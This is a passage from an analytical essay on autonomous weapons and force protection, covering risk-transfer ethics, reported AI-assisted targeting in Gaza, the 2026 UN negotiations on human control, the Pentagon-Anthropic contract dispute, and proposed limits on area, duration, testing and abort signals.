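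They therefore require that autonomous weapons expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They think some weapons could meet these conditions, for example in combat between aircraft or against armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. But if an army could use a remote-controlled drone that made fewer mistakes, their second condition would seem to rule out the autonomous weapon, even if removing the operator made soldiers safer.

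### Killing without mutual risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn objects to riskless killing whether or not a person chooses the target. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals, such as a conscript cook. Kahn's explanation, which Simpson and Müller quote, is that soldiers may harm one another only while they are in "a relationship of mutual risk". If one side faces no danger, he argues, its operations become more like policing. Police officers may not shoot someone for belonging to the wrong group, and need evidence about what that person has done or is about to do.

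Strawser replies that a soldier who fights for a just cause owes an unjust enemy no chance to hit back. Snipers and gunners have long killed people who could not reach them, and few people think they should have to move within the enemy's range. The enemy may also threaten someone other than the attacker, as when a Russian gun crew can't hit a distant drone pilot but can still kill Ukrainian infantry. Kahn's objection is much harder to dismiss when the targets endanger no soldiers, as with the boats that American forces attacked in the Caribbean. If Kahn is even partly right, an army whose soldiers are safe should check its targets more carefully, because it has less claim to be acting in self-defence.

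Martin Shaw's objection to risk transfer is about civilians rather than enemy soldiers. Olsthoorn illustrates it with Kosovo, where NATO's pilots flew high for their own safety and about 500 civilians died.

Drones can weaken this objection, because they can fly low without endangering a pilot. Olsthoorn points out that sending a crewed aircraft instead would make little sense if it put both the pilot and the people below in more danger. That choice would put civilians at greater risk to protect the armed forces' reputation for courage.

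But governments can also use drones to kill people in places where they would never have sent a pilot. Those strikes should be compared with not attacking at all, which would have been safer for civilians. Larry Lewis also found that drones in Afghanistan harmed civilians more often than crewed aircraft did, which is another reason not to assume that drones protect everyone.

### How much risk must soldiers accept?

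The most detailed argument about risk transfer was between four people who all accepted that Israel could fight Hamas. In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israeli military intelligence, published a military ethics for fighting terrorism. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticised it in The New York Review of Books in 2009, after a war in Gaza.

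Walzer had argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that an army may attack a military target even if it expects to kill some civilians, but only if its soldiers don't want those deaths and try to prevent them, "accepting costs" to themselves. He and Margalit asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah had seized Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. They thought Israeli soldiers retaking it should show the same care for the civilians there whether or not those civilians were Israeli.

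Kasher and Yadlin replied that a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls, so soldiers in Manara would have to act like police. They did not think this applied in Gaza. They argued that a "cost" did not have to put a soldier in danger, so the army had met Walzer's standard there by dropping leaflets and making more than 150,000 warning phone calls.

Kasher and Yadlin's best argument, in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), concerns what a state owes its own soldiers, many of whom are conscripts. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform who may ask why the state is risking his life, and that defeating people who attack its citizens is a good reason. But if the state sends him into a building only to protect an enemy's neighbours, it has to justify the added danger separately. They deny wanting soldiers to face no risk, since soldiers in Gaza already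 face mines and tunnels. They also think that telling soldiers to accept "some risk" is too vague, because a commander has to give everyone the same clear orders.

Margalit and Walzer's best reply is that some people don't leave after a phone warning because they are old or sick, or have nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare them has to find out whether they are still there, which will probably put soldiers in danger. Margalit and Walzer also reject the distinction based on territory, because an army attacking a place does not yet control it, and this would be as true of Manara as of Gaza. They accept that a state may run special risks to rescue its own citizens, but not that its soldiers may take less care to avoid killing noncitizens.

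Bohrer and Osiel's survey of this debate also includes the philosopher David Luban's position that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value. This position is more demanding of soldiers than Kasher and Yadlin's, but it doesn't require them to accept a large risk to spare a civilian a tiny one.

Kasher and Yadlin are right that "some risk" is hard to turn into an order, although armies give other orders that need judgment. Margalit and Walzer seem right that a warning does not remove the duty to look for civilians. But the dispute matters less for people who review targets on a screen, because an intelligence analyst who spends an hour on a name instead of 20 seconds is in no more danger. Kasher and Yadlin say an army should accept burdens like this that don't endanger its soldiers. Even on their view, which gives soldiers the most protection, a hurried review is therefore excusable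 only if the delay would put troops at risk.

### Lists of targets in Gaza

In *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy describes three pressures on a democracy at war. It must protect its own civilians, the laws of war require it to spare enemy civilians, and its public is increasingly reluctant to sacrifice soldiers. When these conflict, the state in effect ranks people by how much danger they should face. Levy's *The Gaza Fighting* examines the dispute over whether Israel shifted risk from its soldiers to civilians.

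An article in War on the Rocks argues that Israel did so in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It counts more than 71,000 Palestinians and nearly 2,000 Israelis dead. The difference does not prove this, because Hamas fought from among civilians and many of the Israelis died on the first day. The article relies more on how Israel chose its targets, and says Israel was permissive when its intelligence had gaps.

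Software helped produce those targets. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a tool called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which lists buildings to attack. Another tool, Lavender, rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. According to a 2024 Washington Post investigation of both tools, someone's rating could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed his phone number.

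The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed details of the Lavender targeting system in April 2024, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of Abraham's *Lavender*, the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the officers knew that the system was only 90 percent accurate. In an extract published by Longreads, one officer says that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that the target was a man.

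If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that each person was male would catch only the women among them. One person could check the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name.

The Washington Post's account is less extreme. Its sources said vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm Lavender's prediction, but the army reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that cutting the work in half was acceptable in a war, but "then they sometimes cut all the work".

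The Israeli army denies that software selects its targets. In a statement last updated on October 19, 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Under the army's procedures, an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected military advantage of that attack against the likely harm to civilians and decides whether to strike. The army says these tools make its analysts more accurate.

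Both accounts could be partly true. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the anonymous officers describe what some units did, mostly early in the war. The rules require an analyst to examine each name, but the IDF's statement does not specify how long analysts took. The officers' accounts are hard to check, and a few units may have behaved much worse than the rest. But sources told two separate investigations that confirming a target sometimes meant little more than confirming that he was male. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

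By the usual definitions, people remained in the loop throughout. But if the officers' accounts are accurate, some of them had almost none of the understanding that Article 36 requires.

### Why was the review so short?

One possible reason is that commanders wanted to protect their troops. Israel began its main ground invasion in late October 2023, and killing militants in their homes beforehand left fewer for its soldiers to fight. Kasher and Yadlin argue that an army weighing an attack's advantages against the harm to civilians should count the reduced danger to its soldiers as an advantage. Blaise Misztal, an analyst at a pro-Israel think tank, told The Washington Post that finding and destroying enemy capabilities faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties.

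According to Fortune's summary, officers spent only seconds on each name because the list was long and most of the people on it had little military importance. If protecting troops had been the main reason for the short reviews, the shortest should have been for the most urgent threats, such as a squad about to fire on a tank. But a low-ranking militant asleep at home was rarely such an immediate danger that officers couldn't spend another ten minutes on his file.

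The evidence fits a demand for more targets better than a wish to protect soldiers. According to The Washington Post, the army turned to the Gospel when it was running out of targets and wanted to keep up its pace. A retired chief of staff said that analysts once found 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the software produced 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the intelligence unit behind the software, had written before the war that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets. Israel first used the Gospel in 2021, in an 11-day war without a ground invasion, so its interest in speed began well before its troops were fighting their way through Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

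Still, a long list doesn't force anyone to check it quickly. About 300 soldiers worked in the centre that processed targets. If all of them could have reviewed names, spending an hour on each of the 37,000 would have taken each soldier about 123 hours, or roughly 15 eight-hour shifts. The real delay would have been longer, because not all of them were analysts and they also had buildings to check. But the army could have attacked fewer people while it checked. Instead, it decided to strike so many so soon that there was little time to review each one.

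An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains why faster target production might change such decisions. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on enemy fighters. An army that can find only a few targets usually concentrates on important ones. Once software can list thousands of minor targets, commanders may start attacking people they would have left alone before. The essay presents this as a theoretical argument rather than a finding, but it fits the reports from Gaza.

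Looser rules on civilian deaths probably affected the death toll even more. A former legal adviser to the army told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level terrorist. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, said the number had grown to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The New York Times put it at 20. The IDF says that it makes its assessments separately for each strike and that they follow the law.

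Suppose the army attacked 1,000 low-ranking men at home, 100 of them wrongly identified, and killed an average of five bystanders each time. A perfect review would have prevented the 100 mistaken attacks and saved 500 bystanders, but the other 4,500 would still have died because commanders had accepted their deaths in advance. The 2014 ratio would have ruled out most of these attacks and left analysts more time to review each remaining name, so the looser rule probably also contributed to the brief reviews.

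These explanations overlap, and only internal records could show how much each one mattered. Protecting troops may have made commanders more eager to bomb quickly and more willing to accept civilian deaths. But the duty to spare soldiers unnecessary risk can't justify checking someone's name for only 20 seconds when nobody would have been in more danger if the check had taken an hour.

American forces reportedly also used AI to help select targets in the 2026 strikes on Iran. These strikes could be a useful comparison because the United States fought mainly from the air and had far fewer soldiers near the people it was attacking. It did have troops within range of Iranian missiles, so destroying a mobile launcher quickly could save lives, while a strike on a factory could wait a day. If reviewers spent as little time on factories as on launchers, protecting soldiers would be a poor explanation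 for their haste.

### A platoon leader's mistake

The case for a quick decision is much stronger when soldiers are under fire, as Ray Ramos was in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour battle. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men attacked the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

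One could use this story to argue for autonomous weapons. A person had several sources that agreed with each other, and he still made a terrible mistake. Arkin would say a robot would not have been tired or afraid, and could have waited.

Ramos partly agrees. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the person who decides, not replace him. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple. But a child crouching in a ruined street could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge such a scene by its context and by what people seem to intend, while a computer only compares patterns.

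Ramos fired because he thought the enemy was about to attack his men, but the people harmed by his mistake were Rangers. His case shows that the wish to protect soldiers can be a reason for a more careful review. It doesn't show that a person would judge better than a machine, and future software may interpret a street scene more accurately than he expects.

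## Can promises of human control withstand the pressure to save soldiers?

On November 21, 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will write the rules in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only after that whether the rules become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

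Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had pushed for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations, but The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes both Russia and the United States as reluctant. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

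At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control important for obeying the law but said each state should choose its own forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. American diplomats objected to the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", arguing that it was new and that the laws of war do not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. They wanted the experts instead to spell out what existing law requires, along with measures that help armies comply. Either position would leave commanders a lot of freedom, because Russia would define the control it promised and the United States would promise little more than to obey existing law.

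### A draft that shrank

The experts had already spent three years on a draft. In November 2024 it included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the ban had gone. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, contained a milder statement that such judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It also listed measures that states "should" take:

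- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- A bar on significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism with which it destroys or disables itself.

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, compared it with the June draft and found that many safeguards had disappeared. One would have required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what their weapons do. Another would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. A third would have limited the number of attacks.

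Delegates gave reasons for these cuts. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what words like "traceability" meant, although a speaker from the University of Nottingham offered definitions that engineers already use. Turkey said nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that it wanted predictable weapons, not absolutely predictable ones. Israel also objected to the clause on anticipating effects, arguing that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available before an attack, and that surprises are common in war. The United States thought the clause repeated another one. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the draft without objection.

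Israel's argument works quite well for an artillery shell, because gunners can't foresee everything that will happen where it lands. But they know roughly where that will be. When a weapon picks its own target, what it will hit is one of the effects a commander most needs to anticipate.

The chair removed another paragraph from the experts' text because they could not agree on whether it should say "shall" or "should". The paragraph would have discouraged states from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiations.

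They also argued about word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", and the final report calls for "control and human judgement". In 2025 Pakistan had defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and control as being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack. Portugal and Pakistan feared that with the words reversed, "control" might no longer have to be human. A government could then argue that software that keeps a drone inside a boundary provides enough control.

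Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Before the text was adopted, Turkey said the work should not become a step towards a treaty.

### One commander, five promises

Suppose a brigade loses two drone operators in a week because they have to work near the front to approve each attack. Its commander wants drones that choose their own targets, so that crews can launch them and leave. The commander's options depend on which promise the government has made.

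The weakest promise is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It isn't binding. Under it, states should use "appropriate care", have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't have to have a person choose each target.

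The ICRC's proposals are the strictest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also allow autonomous attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

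| Promise | What it asks for | What the commander could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Article 36 defines it | A timely judgment by someone who understands the weapon and the surroundings | Release the drones for a few minutes over a small area that scouts have just watched |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control, with limits on each mission | Argue that the danger to operators is part of the context, but still set limits |
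| Experts' final report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgement", with fewer safeguards | Make the same argument, without having to limit the number of attacks |
| ICRC proposals | No autonomous attacks on people, and only military objectives by nature | Send the drones against tanks but never against infantry |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate care" and senior oversight | Whatever national policy allows |

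Only the ICRC's proposals would apply regardless of the danger to the operators. That makes them hard to erode, but soldiers would sometimes die because of them, and a government at war might refuse to sign them or might withdraw.

The commander might also avoid the UN text altogether. Before the experts adopted their report, the chair stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" meant a particular formation that personnel had identified themselves, but not a whole category of targets from which the weapon selects, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone launched at one identified column of tanks therefore seems to fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition closely resembles the Pentagon's, and it has the same problem if the tanks scatter before the drone arrives.

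### How a promise gives way

A government under pressure to save soldiers rarely needs to withdraw a promise of human control, because it can usually reinterpret the promise. Governments have good reason to promise only "context-appropriate" control, since a ship's crew with two seconds left can't exercise as much control as a Reaper crew with two hours. But every battle puts somebody's troops in danger. If danger justifies less control when a missile is about to hit a ship, a brigade commander will ask why it doesn't when operators are dying every week, and "context-appropriate" sets no limit that lawyers could cite in reply.

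Exceptions for defence create a similar problem, since nearly every weapon protects someone. Turkey stated for the record that the experts' text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has approved earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navies have had missile defences on ships that work this way since 1980. But the same exception would cover an armed drone that flies over a trench and kills soldiers who shoot at it, even though it is protecting only itself. Most people would accept the exception because they imagine it protecting a ship's crew. The Pentagon's exemption for automatic defences has covered uncrewed vehicles since 2023, although it still excludes attacks on people.

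A person can also continue to approve every strike, under the same rules, while the time for each decision shrinks. If ten analysts each work ten hours a day, they have 6,000 minutes between them. If software sends them 200 possible targets a day, they have 30 minutes for each. At 2,000 targets they have three minutes, and at 20,000 they have 18 seconds, close to what Israeli officers described in Gaza. A commander who says that faster strikes protect the troops will find it easier to ask for more targets than to justify fewer.

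The UN drafts barely address this problem. They cover weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, so software that recommends targets to an analyst falls outside them. The December draft did ask states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons, so a state could comply with the whole text and still allow 18-second reviews of software's recommendations.

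### Does practice make the rule?

Bode thinks diplomats may be arguing about a standard that armed forces have already set. In her view, international norms come from everyday practice as well as negotiated texts. Armies design, test and operate weapons in a certain way, nobody objects, and eventually that way seems normal. She and Watts trace this process in air defence. Over several decades, crews got used to supervising fast systems they only partly understood, and governments treated the crews' brief, passive role as acceptable. That role then became a model of "appropriate" human control, without public debate about whether it was enough.

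If Bode is right, the UN talks started late, and the use of drones that finish their attacks on their own is now setting the next standard in Ukraine. Force protection would speed this up, because few people want to object to a practice that has just saved a crew.

Defenders of flexible wording reply that it lets states keep useful defences. If a treaty required a person to approve every shot, navies would have to switch off the automatic mode of guns like Phalanx or ignore the treaty. Most would probably ignore it, and officers who break a rule in an emergency may take it less seriously afterwards. Governments that would reject anything stricter may also accept flexible wording. The experts' report has gaps, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel all consented to it.

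This is a good argument for letting ships defend themselves, but a narrow exemption could do that just as well. A treaty could let supervised systems fire at incoming missiles and shells and still apply strict rules to a drone searching a village. Governments might later widen the exemption, as the Pentagon widened its own. But they would have to change the text, which other states and journalists would notice, whereas they can interpret the word "appropriate" more loosely without telling anyone.

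Practice can also make control stronger. Customers of the South Korean sentry gun asked for a human decision that no treaty required, and the US Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without permission after they killed a Navy pilot. In both cases, the people who wanted more control were worried about mistakes. Bode's argument therefore explains how a standard can form without anyone deciding on it, but it doesn't imply that the standard always gets weaker.

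### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also make promises about human control by limiting what customers may do with its software. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models on its classified networks when the two fell out over contract terms in early 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep the contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

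Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. He objected that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions, and argued that its restrictions could jeopardise operations and put American troops at risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a public statement on February 26. He said autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI models were too unreliable to control them, and that supplying the models for this purpose would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable.

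Both sides claimed to be protecting soldiers. Parnell worried about a tool that might become unavailable in the middle of an operation, and Amodei about one that might attack the wrong people. Both dangers are real, but the evidence for Amodei's is stronger where a model would choose targets, since much simpler software contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen in 2003. Parnell's concern is more convincing for planning and intelligence work, where a sudden cut-off could do real harm, but Anthropic's two limits did not restrict most of that work.

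The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and did not decide whether software may choose targets.

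Meanwhile the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. Contract language that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon removes a requirement from its own rules, it also removes it from the contract. The main policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the president ordered a rewrite of it three months after the agreement.

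Anthropic's limits didn't depend on Pentagon policy, which made them stronger in theory. But the Pentagon could buy from another company, so a single company's refusal could protect human control only until a competitor agreed to looser terms.

### Rules that protect soldiers too

A rule is more likely to survive a war if few soldiers die because of it and if commanders know in advance how many deaths to expect. Several of the proposed rules meet these conditions fairly well.

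**Limits on area and duration.** A commander who releases an autonomous weapon needs to know who might be there when it attacks. Anyone who could enter the search area before the weapon stops must start within this distance of its centre:

distance = r + v × t

Here r is the radius of the search area, v is the person's speed, and t is the time the weapon may search. For example, r could be one kilometre and v the speed of a civilian car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute.

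| Search time | Distance from the centre | Area the commander must know about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 km | 13 km² |
| 5 minutes | 6 km | 113 km² |
| 20 minutes | 21 km | 1,385 km² |

The search area is only about three square kilometres in each case. Time therefore matters more than one might expect for such a small area, and a rule limiting only the area would do little where there are roads.

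A short time limit makes the weapon less effective because the enemy moves as well. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour from the centre of the circle leave it after two minutes. A weapon with a five-minute limit would miss many moving targets, and crews would have to launch it from nearby or wait until scouts had found the target again. A longer limit carries less risk in places without civilians, such as the open sea or a stretch of front that all the residents have fled.

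**Limits on targets.** The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would restrict an army more, because much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of infantry, and soldiers there also ride motorbikes and drive civilian cars. The army could still attack these soldiers by drone if a pilot chose the target on screen and let software steer the last kilometre. It would lose only the attacks in which no pilot can see the target, and in those nobody would notice a soldier surrendering.

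A rule could require an army to show, before using an autonomous weapon, that the weapon rarely attacks the wrong target. Suppose the rule permits one mistake in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent after about 3,000 tests. As a rule of thumb, the number of mistake-free tests needed is about three divided by the permitted error rate. Showing that a weapon errs less often than Patriot did in 2003, when it attacked about one in every 20,000 friendly flights, would take about 60,000 tests without a mistake.

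Testers can run many of these encounters without explosives, so the main difficulties are finding the time and making the tests realistic. Both sides in Ukraine change their drones constantly, and a new version of the software may behave differently from the one that passed. An army that repeated the full test each time would often fight with old software, which could get people killed. It could instead repeat a smaller set of tests after minor changes and keep the full set for changes to how the weapon recognises targets. Soldiers would benefit directly from these tests, because a weapon that confuses a tractor with a tank may also confuse a friendly tank with an enemy one.

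An army could test its human reviewers as well. Airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. Intelligence managers could add known false targets to the queue, remove them before any strike, and count how many the analysts approved. If analysts reject only 10 of every 100 false targets, their approval means very little. The test would take some of the analysts' time but put no soldier in danger.

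The "and/or" in the December draft would have let a state install a self-destruct timer without an abort signal. A timer is cheap and works under jamming, but it can't respond if a school bus drives into the target area. An abort signal lets an operator call off the attack in that case, as long as the connection works.

The strictest version of this rule would make a drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. In the invented example based on Ukraine, the army might then need 20,000 sorties instead of 4,000. At $400 each, the 16,000 extra drones would cost $6.4 million. Eight more operators would die, and perhaps also some infantry whom the drones failed to protect in time.

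That seems a lot to give up to stop an attack on a target that a pilot chose 30 seconds earlier. A milder rule would let the drone finish that attack but not look for a new target after losing contact. The Pentagon had a rule like this for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles until 2023. The milder rule would still stop drones from attacking if the enemy jams them before they find a target, which is when commanders would most like them to continue alone.

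**Remote control where it suffices.** Under this rule, an army could not use an autonomous weapon if a remote-controlled one would do the job about as well without putting its soldiers in much more danger. Saving soldiers would remain a valid reason for autonomy, but the brigade commander would have to explain why longer cables, satellite links or a safer launch site could not protect the operators.

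Remote control needs trained pilots and extra equipment. If a satellite terminal costs as much as a $400 drone, fitting one to each of 4,000 drones costs $1.6 million. That is less than half the price of a $4 million air defence missile, but a lot for an army that uses up thousands of drones a week. Pilots would be harder to find than terminals. An army as short of people as Ukraine's could truthfully say that remote control keeps its operators safe enough but that it has too few of them. Under the rule, it would then have to admit that it wanted autonomy to save labour, and its government would have to defend that reason in public.
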